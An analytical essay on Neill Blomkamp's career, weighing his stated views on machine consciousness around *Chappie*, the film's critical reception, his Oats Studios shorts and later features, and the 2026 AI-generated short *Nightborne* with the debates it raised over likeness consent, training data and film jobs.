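He was hopeful about how such a machine would behave. He said altruism and empathy have evolutionary benefits, so a machine might feel more empathy than people do and have a wider range of emotions. Make's *Chappie* (2015) also quotes his guess that after 20 years Chappie would be in a place "unfathomable for humans". According to NBC News Clone's *'Chappie' Doesn't Think Robots Will Destroy the World*, a reformatted copy of an NBC News story, he thought the benefits of AI would be immeasurable and that people's fear of it was emotional and not based on facts.

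Powell asked Blomkamp whether he would upload his mind to a robot. "Yeah, absolutely!" he replied. He said he didn't feel that his body defined him, and that people who don't want to live forever weirded him out.

### Whether the statements are consistent

Blomkamp's two views don't fit together very well. The argument from physics works only if arranging matter correctly is enough to make it conscious. If consciousness needs something more, evolution's success with brains doesn't show that engineers could succeed with machines. Blomkamp could keep both views by supposing that the missing ingredient is physical but not electrical, perhaps some feature of living cells. But then silicon might not work, and he had said that it could.

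His answer about uploading has a similar problem. His conditions, such as that the code must not degrade, treat a mind as stored information, a view he had just told Powell he was losing confidence in. He can want to live forever in a robot without believing it's possible, but anyone who doubts that equations can capture consciousness has a good reason to hesitate. The robot might remember his life and talk exactly like him without experiencing anything, and asking it wouldn't show whether it did.

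He also used evolution in two incompatible ways. He told NBC that an AI wouldn't be under the biological limits that govern animals, so people shouldn't assume it would treat them the way they treat the rest of the planet. That is a fair reply to *The Terminator*, but empathy is also a product of biology, and a machine without the pressures behind human aggression could also be without the ones behind human kindness. His argument supports at most the conclusion that nobody knows how a conscious machine would treat people.

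Some of the inconsistency probably arose because Blomkamp was describing both the ideas that had led him to write the film and the doubts he had developed since. At the press conference, he made his case about physics and empathy and then said, "That was the genesis." By 2015 he had moved a little towards the view of his villain, Vincent, whom he conceived as a man who believes that anyone creating AI is walking into God's territory. Blomkamp used similar words himself when he talked to Taylor. But unlike Vincent, who thinks people shouldn't create AI, he had begun to suspect that it was impossible.

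### The scientific criticism

Powell objected that Deon seems to solve one of the hardest problems in science by himself in a single night. Blomkamp said this was partly for the sake of the story and partly a reflection of how he saw creative work. He said he would make an AI simply to see what it did, and that when Deon asks his boss for a robot, it's "like asking for film money". Powell replied that building a conscious machine is a different kind of problem from writing a screenplay.

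Powell also objected that the flash drive could not hold a mind. He cited an estimate that the brain's total information content is 10^42 bits. That is close to a theoretical limit on the information any object of the brain's size and mass could contain, so it is probably far too high as a measure of a mind. But a much smaller estimate still supports his objection. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and one byte for each would come to 100 terabytes. Blomkamp himself spoke of saving petabytes, which are thousands of terabytes.

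Szollosy (2015), reviewing *Chappie* for the British Psychological Society's magazine, made a related complaint about Deon's program, which the film shows as a single data file. He said that nobody can write consciousness into such a file, and that great intelligence isn't the same as emotional self-awareness. His first point is weaker than his second, because the file only has to contain something that can learn, which might be fairly small, rather than an adult mind. But the film never explains why a machine that learns quickly should also be afraid of dying.

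Szollosy still thought *Chappie* worked as a fable about how people learn violence, much as Aesop's fables work without teaching readers about foxes, but he wondered whether the story needed a robot. Seth Fletcher, in Scientific American's *What Chappie Says, and Doesn't Say, About Artificial Intelligence*, enjoyed the film but found its argument too simple because it reverses the usual story of good humans and evil robots. He preferred its idea that robots will become whatever people make of them, but thought the film spoiled it by making most of its human characters rotten.

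Blomkamp generally defended the film by saying that it mattered more to him than the topic. He told Powell that he wasn't making hardcore science fiction, so "I'll bend the topic to make the story work better." That defense excuses the flash drive, but it is a weaker answer to Fletcher, who complained about the story. Vincent's worry about machines that think for themselves is reasonable, and the film would have had a better argument, and probably better drama, if a sane character had voiced it.

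Du Plooy (2024) published the most thorough defense of the film nine years after its release, in *'Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert'*, in the South African journal Image & Text. She argues that critics misread an ironic film. On her reading, Blomkamp deliberately made the human characters flat and stereotyped so that viewers would side with a machine, notice this, and think about how people dehumanize one another. She takes her idea of irony from the theorist Donna Haraway, who also warned that irony is risky because an audience may not share the author's experience. Du Plooy suggests this gap in experience as one reason for the film's poor reception.

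She is persuasive about Chappie himself, and the scene in which he pats a stray dog after a gang has attacked him does what she describes. Her claim that the flat characters are a technique is harder to accept, since a badly written gangster and an ironically flat one look the same on screen. She also quotes Blomkamp as saying that critics missed the theme of nature versus nurture, but in the 2017 interview she cites, the interviewer made that remark and Blomkamp then agreed with it.

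### Original thoughts, in 2015 and 2026

Blomkamp made one checkable prediction when he told Taylor that a program would "fake the Turing test" on roughly Kurzweil's schedule. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Blomkamp doubted that a machine would ever think of things that humans don't.

At the time, this was a reasonable prediction. Fletcher's example of recent progress was a program from Google's DeepMind that had taught itself 49 Atari games and played about half of them as well as a person. Blomkamp was right about computer programs that can pass for human in conversation, which have since become common.

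He was wrong to doubt their originality. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years without finding one, so Claude can't have copied the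 answer from them.

Only strong AI should be able to do that under Blomkamp's definition. Yet Claude is a computer program that carries out instructions at the lowest level, which is how he described weak AI. His two categories overlap because a system can follow rules at one level and produce new ideas at another.

The proof doesn't show that Claude is conscious, because it is valid if each step follows from the ones before, whether or not the system that wrote it had experiences. It therefore leaves Blomkamp's 2015 doubts about electricity and equations unchanged, but he can no longer use originality to tell whether a machine has a mind.

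### Reviews, box office and the 2017 verdict

*Chappie* opened in the United States on 6 March 2015 and took first place at the box office with only $13.4 million. It grossed about $105 million worldwide, including $31.6 million in North America, on a budget of $49 million. Its gross was 2.1 times its budget, a slightly lower ratio than that of *Elysium* and far lower than that of *District 9*. On Rotten Tomatoes, 32 percent of its reviews were favorable, half the figure for *Elysium*. Many critics disliked the mixture of slapstick, gunfire and philosophy, and several compared Chappie to Jar Jar Binks, the much-mocked comic alien in *Star Wars*.

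In a June 2017 interview, Den of Geek's *Looking back at Chappie, with director Neill Blomkamp*, Blomkamp said that the film "didn't work", that the experience had been "unbelievably painful" and that it had probably hurt parts of his career. But he still loved the film. He said that, unlike *Elysium*, it was extremely close to what he had imagined, and that he had felt he got it right until the audience turned on it. Gizmodo's *Neill Blomkamp Explains the Major Problems With His Film Chappie (Updated)* first reported that he had called the film bad, but was later corrected.

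Blomkamp may have been too hard on the audience. Cinemagoers polled by CinemaScore gave *Chappie* a B, the same grade they had given his two earlier features. Far fewer people bought tickets this time, but those who did seem to have liked it about as much as audiences had liked the earlier films.

In the same interview he said that critics had been wrong to treat *Chappie* as a film about AI. He had meant to explore what it is to be sentient, and a robot made it easier to ask whether another kind of conscious being matters as much as a human. He thought it obviously does. He also said the silliness was intentional, because the film was "a grand joke" that wrapped the deepest question there is in a farce. Gizmodo wondered whether he had thought of this afterwards, but decided to believe him. His comments from 2015 offer some support, since he suggested to Powell that the theme wasn't really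 AI and that the subject took a back seat to the story of an innocent in a hostile world. The interviews from that year offer less support for his claim that the film was a grand joke.

Blomkamp had written *Chappie* as the first part of a trilogy, but its results ruled out a sequel. He told Den of Geek that he would rather live in a dumpster than make films just to please an audience.

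## Oats Studios, later features and AI-generated film, 2015 to 2026

In January 2015, before *Chappie* opened, Blomkamp posted drawings online for a sequel to *Alien*, the 1979 horror film, that would have brought back its star, Sigourney Weaver. Fans shared the drawings widely, and the next month Fox agreed to develop the film. Fox was an unlikely partner, given Blomkamp's anger at the studio over *Halo*. That October, Fox put his film on hold so that Ridley Scott, who had directed the original, could make another *Alien* film first. The Verge's interview *District 9 director Neill Blomkamp on why he’s starting his own movie* recounts that Scott's *Alien: Covenant* had overtaken Blomkamp's version by the time it came out in 2017. Fox never revived Blomkamp's film.

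In 2018 Blomkamp signed on to direct *RoboCop Returns* for MGM, a sequel to the 1987 film about a murdered policeman rebuilt as a machine. He left in August 2019, saying he was shooting a horror thriller and MGM couldn't wait for him. *RoboCop* was the third well-known series, after *Halo* and *Alien*, that he had joined without finishing a feature.

### Oats Studios

Blomkamp founded Oats Studios in Vancouver in 2017. He wanted to stay creative in a business that rewards sequels and franchises. The studio would make short films with fully developed worlds and finished effects, and put them online for free. If viewers responded strongly to one, he could develop it into a feature or a series. *District 9* and *Chappie* had both grown out of shorts, but now he would make several at once for that purpose.

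*Rakka*, the first, came out in June 2017 on YouTube and on the computer game store Steam, where viewers could choose to pay. Reptilian aliens have conquered Earth, and Weaver plays the leader of a group of survivors in Texas. Eugene Khumbanyiwa, who played the gang leader in *District 9*, plays a man who has escaped from the aliens with their implants in his head. The film lasts about 20 minutes and doesn't resolve the war. It feels like the opening of something longer, which is sensible for a test but frustrating for anyone who wanted a complete film.

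*Zygote* is more self-contained. Dakota Fanning plays one of two survivors in an Arctic mine who are hunted by a creature made of human body parts. According to the interview *Neill Blomkamp on creating the horrific creature in his latest short film*, body horror and corporate skulduggery attracted Blomkamp to the story. Viewers can understand why the characters are running without knowing the monster's history, so the short works even if no feature follows.

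The film Blomkamp tried hardest to extend was *Firebase*, an alternate history of the Vietnam War in which a soldier called Hines begins to suspect that his world is a simulation. Blomkamp thought this idea could make an interesting feature. He admitted that he hadn't worked out how to raise enough money directly from viewers to keep the studio going, and suggested that a successful feature might pay for more shorts. He then tried to crowdfund a *Firebase* feature, but the campaign failed.

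That was a more useful test than the number of people who had watched the shorts, because watching a free film on YouTube takes only time. The shorts reached a paid service in 2021, when Netflix added the Oats collection, but none of them has become a feature.

### ADAM and real-time rendering

Oats also made two films with Unity Technologies, the maker of Unity, a game engine (software that draws a video game's images and runs its rules). Unity's own team had made the first film, *Adam* (2016), about a prisoner who wakes up in a robot's body. In Blomkamp's sequel, *ADAM: The Mirror* (2017), a mysterious figure called Needalus has freed the androids and offers them the chance to learn who they used to be, according to Christian Today's *Neil Blomkamp teams up with Unity to create new short film*. *ADAM: Episode 3* followed later that year.

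Unity rendered *The Mirror* in real time at 30 frames per second, according to the film platform Labocine. That left about 33 milliseconds to render each frame. The effects studios on *Chappie* could let a computer work on one frame for hours, calculating how light bounces between surfaces. A game engine such as Unity has to take shortcuts, such as working out some of the lighting in advance and using simpler models for distant objects, but the director can move a virtual lamp or camera and see the result immediately instead of waiting overnight.

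The team built its sets and characters with photogrammetry, in which software calculates a 3D model of a real object or person from photographs taken from many sides. King of Computer Media's *The director of “The Ninth Zone” establishes an AI film studio* (2026) says the work took about 25 people six months. *Chappie* needed a far larger effects crew, but it was a much longer film, so the comparison doesn't show how much labor the engine saved.

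### Demonic

Blomkamp spent part of the 2020 lockdown secretly making *Demonic* (2021), a small horror film that he wrote himself. Carly Pope, who had appeared in his shorts, plays a woman whose estranged mother is in a coma after committing a massacre. A medical company invites her to enter a simulation of her mother's mind and talk to her. She meets a demon in the simulation, and the company turns out to be a front for priests who want to fight the demon with guns.

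He filmed the simulated scenes with volumetric capture. The actors performed inside a cage fitted with more than 200 cameras, all recording at once. For every frame, software matched points across pictures from different cameras and used the differences in angle to calculate each point's position in space. It then joined the points into a surface and covered this with the photographed colors. This produced a moving 3D model of the performance, which Blomkamp could put into a digital set in Unity and view from any angle after filming.

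Unlike performance capture, this method records the actor's skin and clothes as well as the movements, so nobody has to build a digital double, but the footage is harder to change afterwards. It also produced rough edges and smeared faces. Blomkamp made the simulation in the story an early, unreliable prototype, which explains these faults. This is a neat solution for the roughly 15 minutes of captured footage, but it doesn't help the rest of the film, where the characters mostly explain the plot to each other.

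Critics disliked *Demonic* more than any of Blomkamp's earlier features, and only about 15 percent of its reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were favorable. It earned well under $1 million in cinemas worldwide, partly because of the pandemic and a limited release. In *Jeden z największych talentów science fiction stawia wszystko na AI*, Piwoński (2026) lists it with *Elysium* and *Chappie* among the films that left Blomkamp without a clear success for years.

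### Gran Turismo and Off the Grid

*Gran Turismo* (2023) was the first feature Blomkamp directed but did not write. Jason Hall and Zach Baylin wrote the script, and Sony, which publishes the racing game of the same name, wanted a film for the game's fans. The film follows Jann Mardenborough, a British teenager who won a competition for players of the game and became a professional racing driver.

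Blomkamp filmed real cars on real tracks, with cameras on the vehicles and on drones that followed them. Mardenborough did some of the driving as the stunt double for Archie Madekwe, who played him. Blomkamp laid graphics from the game over this footage, such as markers showing each driver's position. In one scene, a digital car assembles itself around Jann while he sits at his console. Blomkamp's old method of adding computer images to real places suits this story because its hero learned to drive in a video game.

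The film cost about $60 million and took about $122 million worldwide, twice its budget and almost the same ratio as *Chappie*. Franklin (2026), in *Neill Blomkamp Releases AI Short "Nightborne"*, nevertheless counts it as a recent success. About two-thirds of reviews were favorable, and audiences polled by CinemaScore gave it an A, compared with a B for *District 9*. Many critics found the story formulaic. Some also objected to a change in chronology. Mardenborough's car killed a spectator in a 2015 crash, but the script places the crash before his 2013 podium finish at Le Mans, so that the death becomes a setback for the hero to overcome. Mardenborough defended including the crash, but that doesn't settle whether the film should have changed its date.

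He also worked as chief visionary officer at Gunzilla Games on *Off the Grid*, a shooting game that opened to players in 2024. Its characters have detachable mechanical limbs with different abilities, and players can shoot off an opponent's arm or leg and attach it to their own character. This is probably his most literal use of an idea that goes back to Wikus's arm in *District 9*.

### How Blomkamp made Nightborne

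On 20 July 2026 Blomkamp released *Nightborne*, a 13-minute film whose images all come from an AI model that generates video from text and other inputs. The same day, he announced Barley Studios, a new company for such films.

The film is a mockumentary about a US Army pilot declared dead after her helicopter was shot down over Syria. Her husband has buried an empty coffin. Interviews, mission tapes and recordings by a scientist who abandoned the project gradually reveal a secret program that recovers dead soldiers, puts chips in them and sends them back to fight. Blomkamp set it in the world of *Echopraxia*, a 2014 novel by the Canadian writer Peter Watts. The novel also has soldiers called zombies, but they are people whose consciousness has been switched off to make them fight better.

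In the first stage of the work, the concept artists Nikolas Gekko and Werner Pretorius drew designs to establish how the film should look, and 32 people supplied photographs and voice recordings for the characters. According to Gadget's *Blomkamp's ‘Nightborne’ sends fallen soldiers back to war* (2026), the 32 people did so under likeness agreements, which are contracts that permit the use of a person's face or voice.

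Blomkamp then directed each shot by writing prompts for Seedance 2.0, a video model that the Chinese company ByteDance launched in early 2026. Such a model learns from a huge number of existing clips how things tend to look and move, and how words describe them. To make a new clip, it typically starts with random visual noise and removes it in many small steps, each bringing the clip closer to the prompt. Seedance also accepts pictures, sound and video as guides, so a director can give it a face, a voice and a drawing of a uniform along with the text. It generates a shot's sound together with its images. If the result is wrong, the director changes the instructions and tries again.

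Austyn Daines edited the shots into a film. Terri Tatchell, who had written *District 9* and *Chappie* with Blomkamp, produced it with Steven St. Arnaud, a producer of *ADAM: The Mirror*. Havenhurst Entertainment was also involved. Gadget reports that Blomkamp prompted one shot at a time. This is much more plausible than the claim in The Decoder's *District 9 director Neill Blomkamp releases first short film* that he directed "frame by frame", which would have required thousands of separate instructions for 13 minutes of film.

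This process skips nearly everything that made *Tetra Vaal* difficult. There was no street, camera or actor, so nobody had to track camera movement, record the light on location or erase an actor in a grey suit. But filming in a real street meant that the walls in *Tetra Vaal* stayed in place and the dust and shadows were correct before the artists did anything. In *Nightborne* the model has to generate the walls in every shot, and it can get them wrong.

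### The faults and the defense of them

GamesRadar+'s *District 9 and Gran Turismo director has made a fully AI film* reports that viewers complained about injuries in inconsistent places, actors who seem to have been duplicated, and reactions that feel slightly inhuman. The article also notes strange line readings and buildings that move in the background. Inconsistent injuries can be expected when a model generates each shot separately, with no record of where the wounds were in the last one. On a normal set, a make-up artist keeps photographs to match wounds between shots.

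Many of the comments were angry. "Waited 17 years for District 10, and now this?" one person wrote, referring to the sequel to *District 9* that Blomkamp has discussed for years but never made. Others called the film slop, a common insult for careless AI-generated material, as did The Verge's article *Neill Blomkamp’s new zombie AI ‘film’ is just slop warmed over*. GamesRadar+ wrote that no one seemed happy with the film, but people who post replies aren't a representative sample of everyone who watched it.

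Vitale (2026), in *Nightborne, il corto AI di Blomkamp che sembra già visto*, called the film more a technical exercise than a work able to move anyone. Luke Plunkett was much harsher in Aftermath's *If His Shitty AI Movie Is What Finally Taught You Neill Blomkamp*. He wrote that Blomkamp has only ever been good at putting impressive machines on screen, and that he had now spent an afternoon typing prompts. Plunkett was surely joking about the afternoon, since the film involved agreements with 32 people, design work and editing. He makes a better point about the designers, modelers and animators of the earlier films. He admired their work even when he disliked the films, and he thinks Blomkamp has shown that he respects it less.

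In September 2026 Antonio Cuomo defended *Nightborne* in Movieplayer.it's *Film e Intelligenza Artificiale*. He compared it with *Odysseus: The Fall*, a 135-minute AI-generated feature by Ash Koosha. In Cuomo's view, Koosha's film has faces that change between shots, flat compositions and characters whose eyelines don't meet, while Blomkamp controls the rhythm and light and builds a coherent world. Cuomo argues that the slightly wrong human faces in *Nightborne* suit its body-horror story and make it more disturbing.

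He has a point about the dead soldiers, who ought to look wrong. But much of the film consists of interviews with the living, and if the pilot's husband looks as unnatural as the zombies, the film loses the contrast it needs. Cuomo's comparison is also generous to Blomkamp, because it is far easier to keep 13 minutes consistent than 135. The comparison gives Cuomo some reason to prefer *Nightborne* for its directing, but doesn't show that Blomkamp could make a coherent feature with the same tools.

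King of Computer Media offers another defense, that a mockumentary suits the technology because viewers blame poor textures and compressed images on a cheap camera. Blomkamp has relied on this effect since *Alive in Joburg*. A cheap camera can explain noise, blur and bad focus, but not a building that moves by itself.

### Consent, training data and jobs

The agreements address one objection to AI films, that a producer might copy people's faces and voices without asking them. By all accounts, Blomkamp asked the 32 people for permission, and Cuomo says Blomkamp also paid them. If the contracts were fair, those participants have less to complain about than someone who finds their face copied in a stranger's video.

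But the agreements cover only the people whose likenesses appear in the film. The Decoder also mentions the common complaint that companies train AI models on creative work without consent. The filmmakers, actors and artists whose work may have been used to train the model aren't parties to Blomkamp's contracts, so paying the cast of *Nightborne* doesn't help them. Hiring human concept artists wouldn't fix the problem either. He would need to use a model whose developer had permission for its training material, or persuade ByteDance to get that permission.

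The third complaint, about jobs, would remain even if every clip in the training data were licensed. King of Computer Media expects concept artists, editors and producers to become more important in AI filmmaking, while camera crews, lighting technicians, stunt performers and many visual effects artists lose work. Blomkamp himself started out as a visual effects artist. His short *Nightborne* fits the prediction, since it credits designers and an editor but needed no set or animators. But it doesn't show how many jobs AI replaced, because he might not have made the film without AI.

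### What Blomkamp plans to do with AI

Blomkamp presented *Nightborne* as a test of the whole production process. He said he had been experimenting with AI for years and wanted to make a full feature in the same format. The announcement emphasized human contributions, including "real concept artists" and the faces and voices of real people. The film's YouTube description states that Seedance generated every frame.

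All of this is consistent with his doubts in 2015 about whether a machine could have original ideas. In *Nightborne* he decides what each shot should contain, and the model generates the performance, scenery and camerawork that a crew would have supplied. But actors and camera operators often have ideas of their own, so replacing them with a model he regarded as unoriginal would be a loss.

The Decoder says Barley Studios succeeds Oats, while Franklin and Gadget describe Barley as doing for AI films what Oats has done for traditional ones. The second description is more likely to be right, since starting a company for AI films gives Blomkamp no obvious reason to close Oats.

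Oats had already given Blomkamp control over what he made and let him release films such as *Rakka* directly to viewers. King of Computer Media nevertheless sees Barley as the end of his long struggle with studios, because nobody could stop him from uploading *Nightborne* as studios had stopped *Halo* and the *Alien* sequel. Oats ran short of money because its viewers didn't pay enough. AI could help by making a feature much cheaper, but he would still have to persuade people to buy it, and many of the first viewers of *Nightborne* seemed offended by it even though it was free.

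Blomkamp has not officially left studio filmmaking. In March 2025 the trade press reported that Sony had hired him to write and direct a new *Starship Troopers*, based on Robert Heinlein's 1959 novel about soldiers fighting insect-like aliens. Paul Verhoeven's 1997 film turned the book into a satire of militarism, but Blomkamp's version is supposed to stay closer to the novel. Franklin reported in July 2026 that there had been no news of the film since. In late November, Begeek's *Starship Troopers en 2026, un recasting qui colle enfin au roman* (2026) still described the film as a possibility and suggested its own cast.
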